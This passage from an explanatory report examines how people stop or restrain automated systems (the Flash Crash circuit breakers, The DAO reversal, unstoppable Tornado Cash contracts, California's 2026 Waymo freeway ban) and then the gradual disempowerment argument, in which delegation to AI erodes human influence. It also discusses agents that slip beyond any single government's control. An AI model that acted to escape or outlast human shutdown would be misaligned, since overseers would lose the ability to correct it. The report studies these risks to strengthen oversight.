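| After the close | The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancel more than 20,000 trades |

Like the booksellers' pricing rules, the fund's program followed an instruction that looked sensible but became harmful in combination with other programs. It treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, but much of that volume came from traders passing the same contracts around.

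The exchange's operator, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the rally that followed. CME had an interest in saying so, but the staff report also found that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during those five seconds. The pause did not stop the fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, as prices rose. The pause therefore seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return.

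Many firms in the share market had built their trading programs to stop automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's pause was prudent, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for some shares. A pause protects a market when it applies to everyone at once, because nobody then has to sell while buyers are absent.

Cancelling the trades was a reversal, and the exchanges had to decide afterward which ones to undo. They chose those at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. If a share was at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not.

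Uncertainty about cancellation had also made the crash worse. Firms told the investigators that they held back partly because they feared the exchanges would cancel some of their trades. If a firm had bought a share at a very low price and resold it, the exchanges could cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the firm would then owe a share it did not have. Afterwards, CME Group called for uniform standards, set in advance, for cancelling trades. In the Knight case two years later, the New York Stock Exchange applied stricter rules of this kind and cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight had to bear the losses on its other mistaken trades.

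### How circuit breakers have performed since

In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). These circuit breakers dealt with the problem of exchanges pausing trading separately. A later system, limit up-limit down, sets a moving band of permitted prices for each share. SEC staff explain that trading can continue inside the band and pauses only if the price stays at the edge.

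On 24 August 2015, a fall in Asian markets spread to the United States. Severe price moves triggered more than 1,300 trading halts under the new system, some within a minute of trading starting or restarting, according to ICI, an association of investment funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares traded like a single share. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute these to a surge in trading just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy pulled back. The halts may have made this worse, because a basket is hard to value when some of its shares are not trading.

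The rule itself was partly at fault. If a share had not traded in the opening auction, the system could set its price band around a poor starting price. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the number of pauses fell by more than 75 percent after the exchanges changed how they chose that price. Many of the earlier pauses were probably false alarms.

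The bands also depend on software. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them halted trading in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway shares briefly traded at about $185 instead of more than $600,000. The exchange cancelled those trades.

A separate set of circuit breakers halts the whole share market when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 percent from the previous day's close, according to Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*. Market-wide halts are older than the Flash Crash, but had occurred only once, in 1997, before the pandemic caused four 15-minute halts in March 2020. On the first three of those days, according to the law firm Sidley, prices rose slightly when trading resumed, then fell again and closed lower still.

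The halts still seem to have helped. The World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, selling pressure eased after them and prices reflected information better. It did not find the rush to sell just before a halt that critics of circuit breakers had feared. The federation represents exchanges, so it has a stake in the result, but the two accounts are compatible. In 2010, prices had fallen much further than any news justified, and a pause of a few seconds gave buyers enough time to notice. Prices fell in 2020 because of real bad news, which a pause could not change.

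The American rules have therefore been fairly good at giving people time, though less so when they trigger hundreds of separate halts at once. They depend on a few exchanges handling the trades and one regulator being able to bind those exchanges to common rules. A market in which agents pay each other directly has no equivalent place for a circuit breaker.

### Two blockchain cases

Completed blockchain payments are hard to reverse because blockchain designers meant them to be final. In 2016, however, users of Ethereum, then the second-largest blockchain, undid a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that had raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's members were to vote on how to invest the money.

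On 17 June, someone found that the fund's program paid out a member's money before reducing that member's balance. The thief's program repeatedly requested the same payment before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

The fund's rules happened to hold the money in a separate account for several weeks before the thief could spend it. Ethereum's developers used that time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. On 20 July, most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted the new version. It changed the balances that had resulted from the theft but left the record of the theft in the ledger.

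The reversal was possible because the stolen ether had not moved on, most of the network's operators agreed, and the theft was large enough to persuade them to act. Only a small share of ether's holders had voted in the informal poll beforehand, so there was little basis for saying the decision represented everyone. A minority rejected the reversal because the thief had only used the program as written. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

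Without such an agreement, a system can become impossible to stop, as Tornado Cash did. This Ethereum service mixes many users' deposits so that an observer cannot tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. In 2020, its developers gave up the key that would have let them change its core contracts. After that, nobody could pause, correct or remove those contracts.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use it. Its website went offline and its use fell sharply, but the contracts kept working for anyone willing to send them instructions directly. In November 2024, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody could own or control the contracts, so they were not property it could block. The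 Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Courts can punish developers even when the developers can no longer shut down their program. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The sentence may deter others from publishing similar programs, but it could not stop Tornado Cash, because Pertsev no longer had a way to switch it off.

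A claim that nobody can alter a contract usually means that no single person can. Ethereum's operators could in principle have blocked the Tornado Cash contracts by changing the network again, as they did in 2016. But by 2022 the network had far more users, many of whom valued the privacy that Tornado Cash offered, and there was no single theft to put right. An agent that keeps its money and rules in such contracts would be similarly hard to stop, although it would still need computing power from someone.

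### A restriction on Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had a much easier task when it restricted Waymo's driverless cars in November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV changed the company's permit on 11 November to exclude freeways, while rides on city streets continued.

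The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because people work in these closures. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Waymo had paused freeway rides, recalled its cars and later resumed the service, but the problem came back. This time the ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

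The DMV could impose this restriction because Waymo needs a state licence to carry passengers without a driver. It could change the terms without first winning a lawsuit or proving that anyone had been hurt. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order also covered the permit for driverless testing, so the company could not relabel its freeway trips as tests.

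It also mattered that one company, Waymo, operates every car and can take the whole fleet off the freeways by changing the routes it allows. If thousands of owners had each installed their own driving software, the DMV would have had to find and persuade them one by one.

Finally, passengers had a fallback, since many could still take a Waymo on city streets and others could drive or call a taxi. Freeways are also easy to tell apart from streets, so the DMV could forbid the dangerous freeway driving without ending the useful service on streets. It would be much harder to restrict an agent to "fair" negotiations.

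Waymo also chose to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV had no authority. The public did not learn of the DMV's order until 17 November, six days after it took effect.

The restriction may also reduce safety. Waymo says that its cars have 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. If that held on freeways, passengers who switched to human drivers would face more risk. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel, not just freeways, and an average is little help in judging the risk from a rare fault that sends several cars towards a road crew.

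### When nobody can use the switch

Even a working off switch is useless if pressing it would do more harm than the fault. A driverless car that shuts down at 65 miles an hour becomes a hazard, so it needs somewhere safe to stop. If the agents running a freight company were making false payments, cutting them off would end the payments but also leave lorries full of vaccines without a destination. People will therefore tolerate worse faults in more essential services before switching them off.

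Shared infrastructure makes it harder to shut down one use of an agent system without disrupting others. One AI model may run a freight company's bookings, a hospital's staff rota and a city's housing list. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can withdraw the model from everyone, but it may not know which customers currently depend on the model. The hospital could lose its rota because of a fault that matters only to the freight company.

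Authority may also be spread over many countries. An agent's owner might live in Texas and rent a computer in Ireland, while the agent trades on a marketplace in Singapore and harms a buyer in Brazil. Each government can stop one part, and the agent may be able to carry on without it. Even inside the European Union, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office in ways that could delay an intervention. They add that regulators who rely on occasional inspections lack suitable tools for intervening in what agents do.

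Some effects of an agent's actions persist after it stops. A hospital cannot retrieve a drug that a patient has taken, and nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked medical file. Knight Capital's trading program stopped after 45 minutes, but the firm still owned billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, and selling them determined how much it lost.

A government may also hesitate to shut agents down because its economy depends too heavily on their work, even if it has the technical means to do so.

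### Making a stop usable

A staged shutdown closes a system in steps. The freight company could first forbid new bookings, then let the lorries already on the road finish their trips, then move the remaining work to people, and finally cancel the agents' passwords. But the fault continues in the meantime. Suppose an immediate shutdown would cost €300,000 in spoiled goods and missed deliveries, while a staged one would take six hours and cost €40,000, plus whatever the fault costs during those hours. If the fault costs €10,000 an hour, the staged shutdown is cheaper, at €100,000 in total. If it costs more than about €43,000 an hour, the company should shut the system down immediately.

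Operators have to decide in advance at what thresholds to disconnect a program, because they will not decide well while they are losing money. Drills help to show whether staff know these thresholds. A drill at Knight Capital would probably have revealed within minutes that nobody knew when to disconnect the trading program.

Drills carry their own risks. In October 2011, Knight tested its recovery plans over a weekend with made-up data, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A company can limit this risk by practising on one depot on a quiet morning, but a small drill may miss faults that appear only when everything stops together.

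A manual fallback lets people take over the most important work, but not all of it, for the same reason that they cannot review it all. If the freight company's agents make 20,000 decisions an hour and people need to handle only the most urgent 2 percent, at four minutes each, the company needs about 27 people working at a time, or 112 on the payroll to cover the whole week. At €50,000 each, they would cost €5.6 million a year, mostly to wait for an emergency. Giving them ordinary bookings to handle would keep them in practice and recover some of the expense, but agents do that work more cheaply.

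Delays are probably the best value of the four, at least for acts that nobody can undo. They keep a mistake reversible for longer, though they don't prevent it. The DAO's investors got their money back largely because the fund's own rules made the thief wait. For most payments, the direct cost is small. If the freight company pays out €2 million a day and holds each payment for a day, it can even earn about €274 a day in interest at 5 percent a year, at the hauliers' expense. The main drawback is that hauliers who need cash may charge more or work for someone else.

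The company could therefore delay only large payments to hauliers it has never paid before. The delay has to be long enough for staff to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. If an agent approves €18,400 for a fraudulent haulier at 2:14 am and the first member of staff arrives at 8 am, a one-hour delay would end before anyone could check the payment. A delay until noon would give staff four hours to find the fraud and cancel the payment. Honest new hauliers would also have to wait. Someone would need the power to waive the delay for urgent payments, such as a fee to release vaccines from a port, but fraudsters would soon learn to describe every invoice as urgent.

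## How dependence on agents can remove the power to intervene

People can keep all their legal powers to stop agents and still lose the practical ability to use them. A city that has dismissed its housing officers can revoke its agents' access at any time, but it will then have no one to assign flats to tenants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this problem to a whole society. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small, sensible acts of delegation, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

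The paper discusses two similar earlier scenarios. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a world that keeps getting better at improving whatever is easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes, while people lose the ability to steer it towards what they want, such as actual safety. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another and gradually slip out of human control. Kulveit and colleagues extend these scenarios to states and culture.

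### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes, consent and military service.
2. AI will become able to supply almost all of this, better or more cheaply.
3. Firms and states that keep relying on people will lose out to rivals that do not.
4. A loss of human influence in the economy, the state or culture makes influence in the other two harder to keep.

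Dependence on agents can shrink human influence until people can't win it back, but dependence alone is not enough to cause this. A hospital depends on its electricity supplier, for example, yet the supplier does not decide whom the hospital treats. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

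A government's need for people's work and cooperation limits its power in ways that no constitution mentions. One reason governments build schools and clinics is that healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Governments also rely on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content.

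Competition would then make it hard to keep relying on people. If a freight company pays human dispatchers €6 a booking while its rival pays €0.10 for agents, it will probably have to switch to agents or close. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't.

The premise about reinforcement is meant to explain why people would not simply use one kind of power to protect another. Suppose voters want a law that reserves some jobs for people. Automated firms have the motive and the money to lobby against it and pay for films and articles that make it look backward. If the law doesn't pass, the firms grow and can spend more to oppose the next attempt.

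Culture could also change in ways that used to be impossible. A belief that made its followers stop working or eating would once have died out with them. If machines do the work, a society can stay rich and powerful while such beliefs spread.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a country's workers earn €200 billion a year and its firms make €40 billion in profit. The state taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 25 percent, so it collects €60 billion from wages and €10 billion from profits. Twenty years later, agents do most of the work. Wages have fallen to €50 billion and profits have risen to €400 billion, so at the same rates the state collects €15 billion from wages and €100 billion from profits.

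The state is richer than before, with €115 billion instead of €70 billion, but wages now provide 13 percent of its revenue instead of 86 percent. Suppose also that ten firms make half of all profits:

| What citizens or firms can do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All workers strike for a month | The state loses €5 billion in tax, and most production stops | The state loses €1.25 billion, and most production continues |
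| A tenth of workers emigrate | The state loses €6 billion a year | It loses €1.5 billion a year |
| The ten largest firms leave | The state loses €5 billion a year | It loses €50 billion a year |
| Soldiers refuse an order | The order fails | Machines may carry it out |
| Citizens vote | One vote each | One vote each |
| Citizens own shares | Dividends add a little to most people's wages | Shareholders are rich, and the others rely on wages or the state |
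| Citizens go to court | A judge can overrule the state | A judge can overrule the state if officials, or their agents, obey |

Citizens lose most of the power that came from being needed, but they keep their votes, property and legal rights. They could use their votes to recover their lost income. Their wages after tax have fallen by €105 billion, from €140 billion to €35 billion. If the state raised its tax on profits from 25 to 40 percent, it would collect €175 billion in total, enough to pay for the original €70 billion of public services and replace all the lost income. The firms' owners would still keep €240 billion.

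The money therefore exists, but it is hard to make the state collect it. The ten largest firms can threaten to withdraw nearly half of the state's revenue, while citizens can only threaten to vote for someone else. Whether the citizens' threat is enough depends on how firmly the state is bound to accept an election result it dislikes.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that states that live on oil have little incentive to look after their people, and that a state living on taxes from AI would be similar. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have spent much of their oil income on public jobs and services. But their citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so the two countries are better evidence about lost influence than about poverty.

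Norway also earns a lot from oil but has remained a democracy, probably because its elections and courts were well established before it found any. This suggests that timing matters, and *Position* similarly urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

### Wages when machines can do all work

In the example, wages simply fell. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives what would happen to them in an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or compute. People and machines can both do any job:

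work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of labour)

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. He assumes that compute grows without limit. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, it would hold back everything else and become valuable enough to be worth automating. The economy therefore eventually automates all bottleneck work, though it may leave some supplementary work to people.

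In the simplest case, all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill. Total output is then

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C* × *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of workers, *C* is the compute needed to replace one worker in the hardest job that worker can do, and *A* is the value that one unit of compute produces. A worker adds as much as *C* units of compute would, so the wage is *A* × *C*. Labour's share of all income is *C* × *H* ÷ (*Q* + *C* × *H*).

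Suppose that there are 100 workers, that replacing each one takes 10 units of compute, and that a unit produces €5,000 a year. Each worker earns €50,000:

| Compute | Total output | Total wages | Income from compute | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | €10 million | €5 million | €5 million | 50% |
| 9,000 units | €50 million | €5 million | €45 million | 10% |
| 99,000 units | €500 million | €5 million | €495 million | 1% |

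Wages do not fall, but they stop growing with the economy. Labour's share falls towards zero because everything else grows.

Owners of compute prosper in the model, which does not specify who they are. If each of the 100 workers owned an equal part of the 99,000 units, each would receive €4.95 million a year on top of the €50,000 wage. If one person owned all of it, the other 99 would live on the wage alone, though labour's share would still be 1 percent. Restrepo mentions a universal income and public ownership of compute as ways to spread the gains.

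In the model, workers can also lose influence without losing income. If all 100 workers stopped work, output would fall by half in the first row of the table and by 1 percent in the last. In the last row they would still earn as much as before, but hardly anyone would notice a strike, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

He also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much as a group. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, workers in the zone would have to outbid firms that use AGI to get it. Individuals can still lose even if total wages don't fall. If firms automate each job as soon as the software exists, people with just one skill can see their pay drop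 suddenly.

Other economists have reached different results from different assumptions. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, includes cases in which automation makes wages collapse, although fast technological progress may raise them again later. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that machines can never do some essential physical work. If compute is also finite, labour's share of income settles above zero, so a strike by the people who do that work would still harm the economy.

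*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) objects that people will still be needed because somebody has to verify what agents do. It argues that growth without enough checking would produce output that only looks valuable. The need for checking would preserve some human influence if firms paid for it. But a freight company saves money by skipping the checks, and other people may bear much of the resulting harm.

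### Four disputes

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the premise that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. People who earn no wages can still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If machines earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if machines do earn something, a state can tax it. Pensioners already live this way, doing little paid work, and governments treat many of them well.

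The paper argues in reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, and that people without wages have more to lose if that protection fails. A worker who loses their savings can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry. The paper also questions whether income held in people's names would give them power. Britain's tax agency, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money it collects.

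The comparison with kings supports the argument less than it seems to, because English kings noticed when they were losing their powers. Charles I fought a civil war over his and was beheaded. Still, pensioners are a poor guide to a society without workers, because they live in an economy that needs their children's work. Nobody has observed a state that needs almost none of its citizens and has to decide whether to keep its promises to them.

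The second dispute is whether replacing people removes their interests from decisions. Davidson thinks that handing control to AI systems could be very good if the systems are aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what people want. Human officials can be selfish and incompetent, and everyone could have an agent to represent their political interests. The woman waiting in a hostel might be better served by an agent that constantly argues her case than by a vote every four years.

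One question is whom these systems would be aligned with. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, which would leave ministers to sign whatever it drafts. If it served the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to hand over power step by step even if every system is aligned with its user and developer. The woman's advocate would help her only if officials had to listen to it and it were as good as the landlords' agents.

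People who are optimistic about AI usually point to past automation. Machines took over most farm work, and people moved to other jobs and became richer. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to be like the crane, which spared people from carrying steel while they went on building skyscrapers. Critics of this view accept that technology has usually made people better off, but they think it did so while the economy still needed people for everything the machines could not do. The two sides disagree about how completely AI will replace people. In Restrepo's model, people may lose influence even if living standards keep rising, so past income growth doesn't settle whether they will keep it.

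The last dispute is about competition and reinforcement. Davidson points out that the few states and companies that lead in AI deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A gradual process also gives people time to understand and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that the paper describes only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people who feel threatened to organise, resist and change course, perhaps violently.

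Resistance of this kind already exists on a small scale, as when California took Waymo's cars off its freeways, though passengers there had other ways to travel. The paper argues that the pressure to delegate also affects the people who would have to coordinate. Rivals may agree that everyone should slow down but still fail to agree on how to share the benefits. A leader might even accept a lifetime of wealth in exchange for leaving control to machines afterwards, and each leader who does so puts pressure on the others.

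Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power in a few people is about ten times as likely as aligned systems disempowering everyone. The example of the state supports him, since the owners of its ten largest firms gain influence as everyone else loses it. The argument for gradual disempowerment is therefore more convincing as a claim about most people than about everyone, though the difference may matter little to a citizen who has no way to stop the agents.

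### The evidence in late 2026

If institutions had begun to manage without people, the labour market should show it first. American unemployment is low, at 4.0 percent ("November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs", HRD America, December 2026). New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026).

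Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month, so by this count AI accounts for roughly 3 in every 1,000 layoffs. Layoffs attributed to AI fell to about 1,200 in October 2026.

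The count of AI-linked layoffs misses jobs that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Using a model, Goldman estimated that affected industries were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Young people seem to have suffered most. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

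AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in construction connected to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

These figures suggest that replacement is not yet well under way, but they are little guide to whether it will come. Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of workers eventually, with the losses concentrated in recessions. The share of American jobs held by clerks, secretaries and machine operators fell in steps, during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. The next recession will therefore be a better test than the calm conditions of 2026.

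A low unemployment rate also doesn't show that people can still manage without agents, because someone who approves an agent's work all day has a job but may have forgotten how to do the work. The best evidence of this danger is still indirect, such as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. Researchers at MIT have built a model of how a community could lose knowledge this way, though it doesn't show that this has happened. In the model, very accurate agents give people so little reason to learn that the knowledge the community shares falls below a critical level.

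*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for potential disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic, another copy of Claude filtered out technical conversations, such as requests for help with code, and rated whether each of the rest could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for disempowerment. The ratings cover only what people and the chatbot wrote, so they cannot show how many people later acted against their own values.

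There is even less evidence that people have lost political influence. Albania has an AI minister, but an elected politician kept formal authority. Delaware has a financial interest in its plan for companies managed by agents. That fits the argument that states serve whoever pays them, but states competed for companies' business long before AI.

### Measuring human influence

Most of these figures measure how much people use AI or how many have jobs. The website *Tracking AI Influence* is one attempt at a broader picture, with indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption can mean opposite things. A programmer whose agent writes all her code may have lost control of her work, or she may be building things she couldn't have built alone.

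*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring who can decide by tracking *decisive coalitions*. A group is a decisive coalition if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and the coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. The proposed measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems they contain.

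Suppose that a housing board of five decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If agents replace the members one at a time, the coalitions change as follows:

| Agents on the board | Minimal coalitions with only people | Mixed | With only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each step replaces one of the five members with an agent, but the first step removes six of the ten three-person majorities that people can form without an agent. After the third step, the two remaining people cannot decide anything without an agent's vote, while the three agents can decide alone. The share of human members does not reveal this change, because it falls by 20 percentage points at every step.

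Human influence can also shrink if the board shrinks, or if agents choose what it considers. Suppose five people sit on the board, but an agent picks the three allocation plans they can choose from. All ten human coalitions remain, but they may be unable to house the woman in the hostel because no plan includes her. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. To detect it, someone would have to examine the plans the agent left out.

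In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how widely a system's authority extends. A falling override rate is ambiguous. If housing officers rejected 10 percent of rankings last year and 2 percent this year, the agents may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking the rankings. Planted errors, like the freight company's fraudulent invoices, would show which had happened.

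Mathematicians have tried to define a person's power directly, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares their definitions. One measure, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. A person who receives a large income whatever she does would score highly, although she controls nothing. Another, called empowerment, measures how much her actions can affect the future, but ignores whether she can get anything she wants. A remote control with a thousand unlabelled buttons would give her a high score. A useful test of influence would have to measure both how much she controls and whether that control helps her get what she wants.

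### Safeguards and what they would have to detect

Proposed safeguards depend on measurements like these, because a rule that protects human influence is useless if nobody can tell when someone breaks it:

| Safeguard | What someone would have to detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of people in important decisions | Whether those people really judge, or approve everything | Careful review costs time that rivals may not spend |
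| Limits on what AI systems may own or decide | Who controls an asset behind a chain of companies | Business may move to places without limits |
| Taxes on the work that AI does | How much AI a firm uses, including on computers abroad | The firms that pay the tax can lobby against it |
| Agents that represent each citizen | Whether an agent serves its user or its developer | Richer people may have better agents |
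| Regular tests of whether people can take over | How quickly and how well they do the work | People need practice in jobs that agents do more cheaply |

Kulveit and colleagues propose versions of the limits, the taxes and the citizens' agents. They concede that holding AI back means giving up some of its benefits, and that one country's limits are hard to keep if other countries don't adopt them. They also want research on how to keep a whole system of institutions in line with human interests, since making each agent obedient would not achieve that.

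Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. These tests are probably the best place to start, because an organisation can run them without an international agreement and they measure the ability that all the other powers rely on. For two weeks each year, the housing office could have officers allocate the flats in one district without the agents. If the officers handled 300 applications in the first year and only 90 in the third, the city would know that it was losing the ability to replace its agents, and it could retrain the officers while it still had some.
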